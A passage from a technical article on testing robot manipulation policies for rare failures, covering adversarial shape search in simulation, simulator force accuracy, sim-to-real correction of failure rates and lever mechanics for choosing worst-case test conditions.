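| 50 | Toyota Research Institute, real robot | 5.8% |
| 200 | Toyota Research Institute, simulation | 1.5% |

These groups were comparing policies to find which works better, not certifying a robot, and such comparisons can be made with fewer trials. *Physical AI* describes a method that checks results as they come in and stops once the answer is clear, which reduces the number of trials by up to 32%. Arkhangelskiy compares how long policies take to succeed, not only whether they do. This let him distinguish two pairs of fairly similar policies with at most 30 runs per object, whereas comparing success rates would have taken hundreds.

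Neither method reduces the testing needed to rule out rare failures. A robot that works fast because it pushes hard could even score better in a comparison of completion times.

### Searching for failures in simulation

Another way to find rare failures is to search for them deliberately. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this by changing the shapes of objects. Their software moves chosen points on an object's surface, runs the policy on the altered object in simulation, and keeps the shapes on which the policy does worst. It then varies those shapes and repeats the process. The search needs only the policy's results, so it suits the outcome view.

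In simulated grasping, the search cut the success rate by an average of 76% of its original value. Random changes to the same points cut it by 65%. The researchers then printed some of the worst shapes. A real arm inserted an ordinary plug in 90% of attempts, but two altered plugs in only 22.5% and 55%, with 40 attempts each. After further training in simulation on those shapes, its success rates with the altered plugs rose to 90% and 82.5%.

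That insertion policy worked from measured positions instead of images, so the plug's shape was effectively a hidden variable for it. The same kind of search could vary a lid's stiffness or a fulcrum's position, and look for the highest force at the tip instead of the lowest success rate. But the results can't be used in the 3/n formula, because the software deliberately picks difficult cases. They don't show how common a failure is, and if the search finds no failures, it may only have been a poor search. After a policy has been trained on the shapes it failed on, the engineer also needs new shapes to test it.

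Searching for excessive force in a simulator is reliable only if the simulated forces are accurate. *Proprioceptive Finger Force Estimation for Reliable Box Manipulation* (2026) compares a real robot finger with its model in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. Over the same three taps, the real and simulated forces typically differed by 5.3 N (root-mean-square error). The comparison covered only one finger and one sequence of taps.

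Simulated contact forces also depend on how the simulator calculates them. *GS-Playground* (2026) reports that MuJoCo's contact forces on a held cube oscillated widely with one time-stepping rule and were nearly steady with another. *A Unified Complementarity-based Approach for Rigid-Body Manipulation and Motion Prediction* (2026) reports that MuJoCo produced forces with no physical cause when an object slid or broke contact, and in one case added energy to the motion. Both papers present rival simulators, so their developers had a reason to look for such faults. Still, an error when contact breaks would be serious for prying, because the splinter flies at that moment.

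Calibrating a simulator against measured forces helps. Xiang and colleagues adjusted the stiffness and starting tension of a simulated door handle until its force curves had the same shape and order as those of three printed handles. This shows that a simulator can reproduce forces that have already been measured, but it is weaker evidence that the simulator would get other forces right.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) proposes combining simulated and real trials to get valid confidence intervals from few real trials. One approach is to run some cases both in simulation and in reality, then correct the simulated failure rate by the average difference. If a robot fails in 4% of 10,000 simulated cases, and in 100 paired cases it fails 5 times in simulation and 7 times in reality, the corrected estimate is 4% + 2% = 6%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*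 reports that such a correction saves up to a quarter of the real trials when the paired results agree closely, and none when they are unrelated. The correction helps little with very rare failures, because the real trials will probably contain none.

### Tools nobody tested

Trials with the steel bar show little about what the robot will do with a garden spade, however many it passes. Defenders of the mechanism view can argue that a model of force would solve this problem, because the lever rule holds even for ratios nobody has tried. A controller that used the rule correctly would therefore be safe with tools it had never held.

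An engineer who wants to rely on a controller's learned model of force has to test whether the controller uses it correctly. A network can encode a quantity and still use it wrongly, as with drag in the simulations by Tan and colleagues. The engineer has to vary the tools, compare the model's predictions with sensor readings, and check that the robot's push follows the predictions. These checks are also behaviour tests, with the same limits on what a given number of trials can show.

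Suppose an engineer tests a robot with 20 tools, and the next tool comes from the same mixture. The chance that the force model's error is larger on the new tool than on any of the 20 is 1 in 21, or about 5%. The same calculation applies directly to peak force. If the robot never exceeded 700 N with the 20 tools, the chance that it will with the next one is also at most 1 in 21. A model of force therefore adds nothing to this guarantee for tools like those already tested.

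The model matters for tools outside the mixture, where neither calculation applies. Confidence there requires a reason to expect the same relation to hold. The lever rule has worked for levers of many sizes and materials, and it fails in known ways, such as when the lever bends or slips. Engineers don't yet have comparable grounds for trusting a rule that a network learned from a few thousand demonstrations.

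This favours keeping the model outside the network, at least for now. To predict what happens with the spade, an engineer needs to know how hard the robot will push and what force that push produces at the tip. The lever rule gives only the second. If a certified limit caps the push at 30 N, the engineer can calculate the highest steady force at the tip of any spade whose lever ratio is known.

### Using mechanics to choose the tests

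Knowledge of mechanics is useful to the tester even if the controller has none. Five hidden variables with five values each give 3,125 combinations, and testing each combination 30 times would take nearly 94,000 trials. The tester can use mechanics to identify which combinations are likely to be the worst.

Take a controller that always sends the pry bar's hand to a target 150 mm ahead, with the usual low-level stiffness of 1,000 N/m. An engineer might assume that the stiffest load is the most dangerous. With a lever ratio of 20, the earlier formulas give these results:

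| Stiffness of the load | Force at the tip | Energy stored in the load |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 N/m | 600 N | 1.8 J |
| 400,000 N/m | 1,500 N | 2.8 J |
| 1,000,000 N/m | 2,140 N | 2.3 J |
| 10,000,000 N/m | 2,880 N | 0.4 J |

The stiffest load is the most dangerous to anything under the tip, but the danger from splinters is greatest when the load's stiffness is 400,000 N/m. At that value, the load's stiffness as felt at the hand equals the stiffness of the low-level controller. An engineer who tested only the softest and stiffest loads would miss this peak.

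The same can happen with the position of the fulcrum. For a load of stiffness k, a lever ratio R, a low-level stiffness K and a target a distance d ahead, the force at the tip is

F = K k d R / (K R² + k)

With the original load of 100,000 N/m, ratios of 5, 20 and 41 produce forces of 600, 600 and 345 N. If the limit is 700 N, the controller passes all three tests, but a ratio of 10 produces 750 N, and every ratio between about 7 and 15 exceeds the limit. If a controller instead pushes until it senses 30 N, its force at the tip rises steadily with the ratio, so the engineer should test it at the highest ratio.

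A learned policy won't follow either pattern exactly, so these values are starting points for a search. If the measured forces differ from the formula, either the policy is adjusting its push or something else, such as slipping, is affecting the contact.

Matching the stiffness of the load to the lever ratio can also make the earlier fulcrum test stricter for a controller that relies only on force readings. Through a lever of ratio R, a load of stiffness k feels like k/R² at the hand. A load of 100,000 N/m at a ratio of 20 and one of about 420,000 N/m at a ratio of 41 therefore both feel like 250 N/m. The robot's force readings are then identical, and the controller can tell only from the visible position of the fulcrum that the same push puts about twice as much force on the second load.
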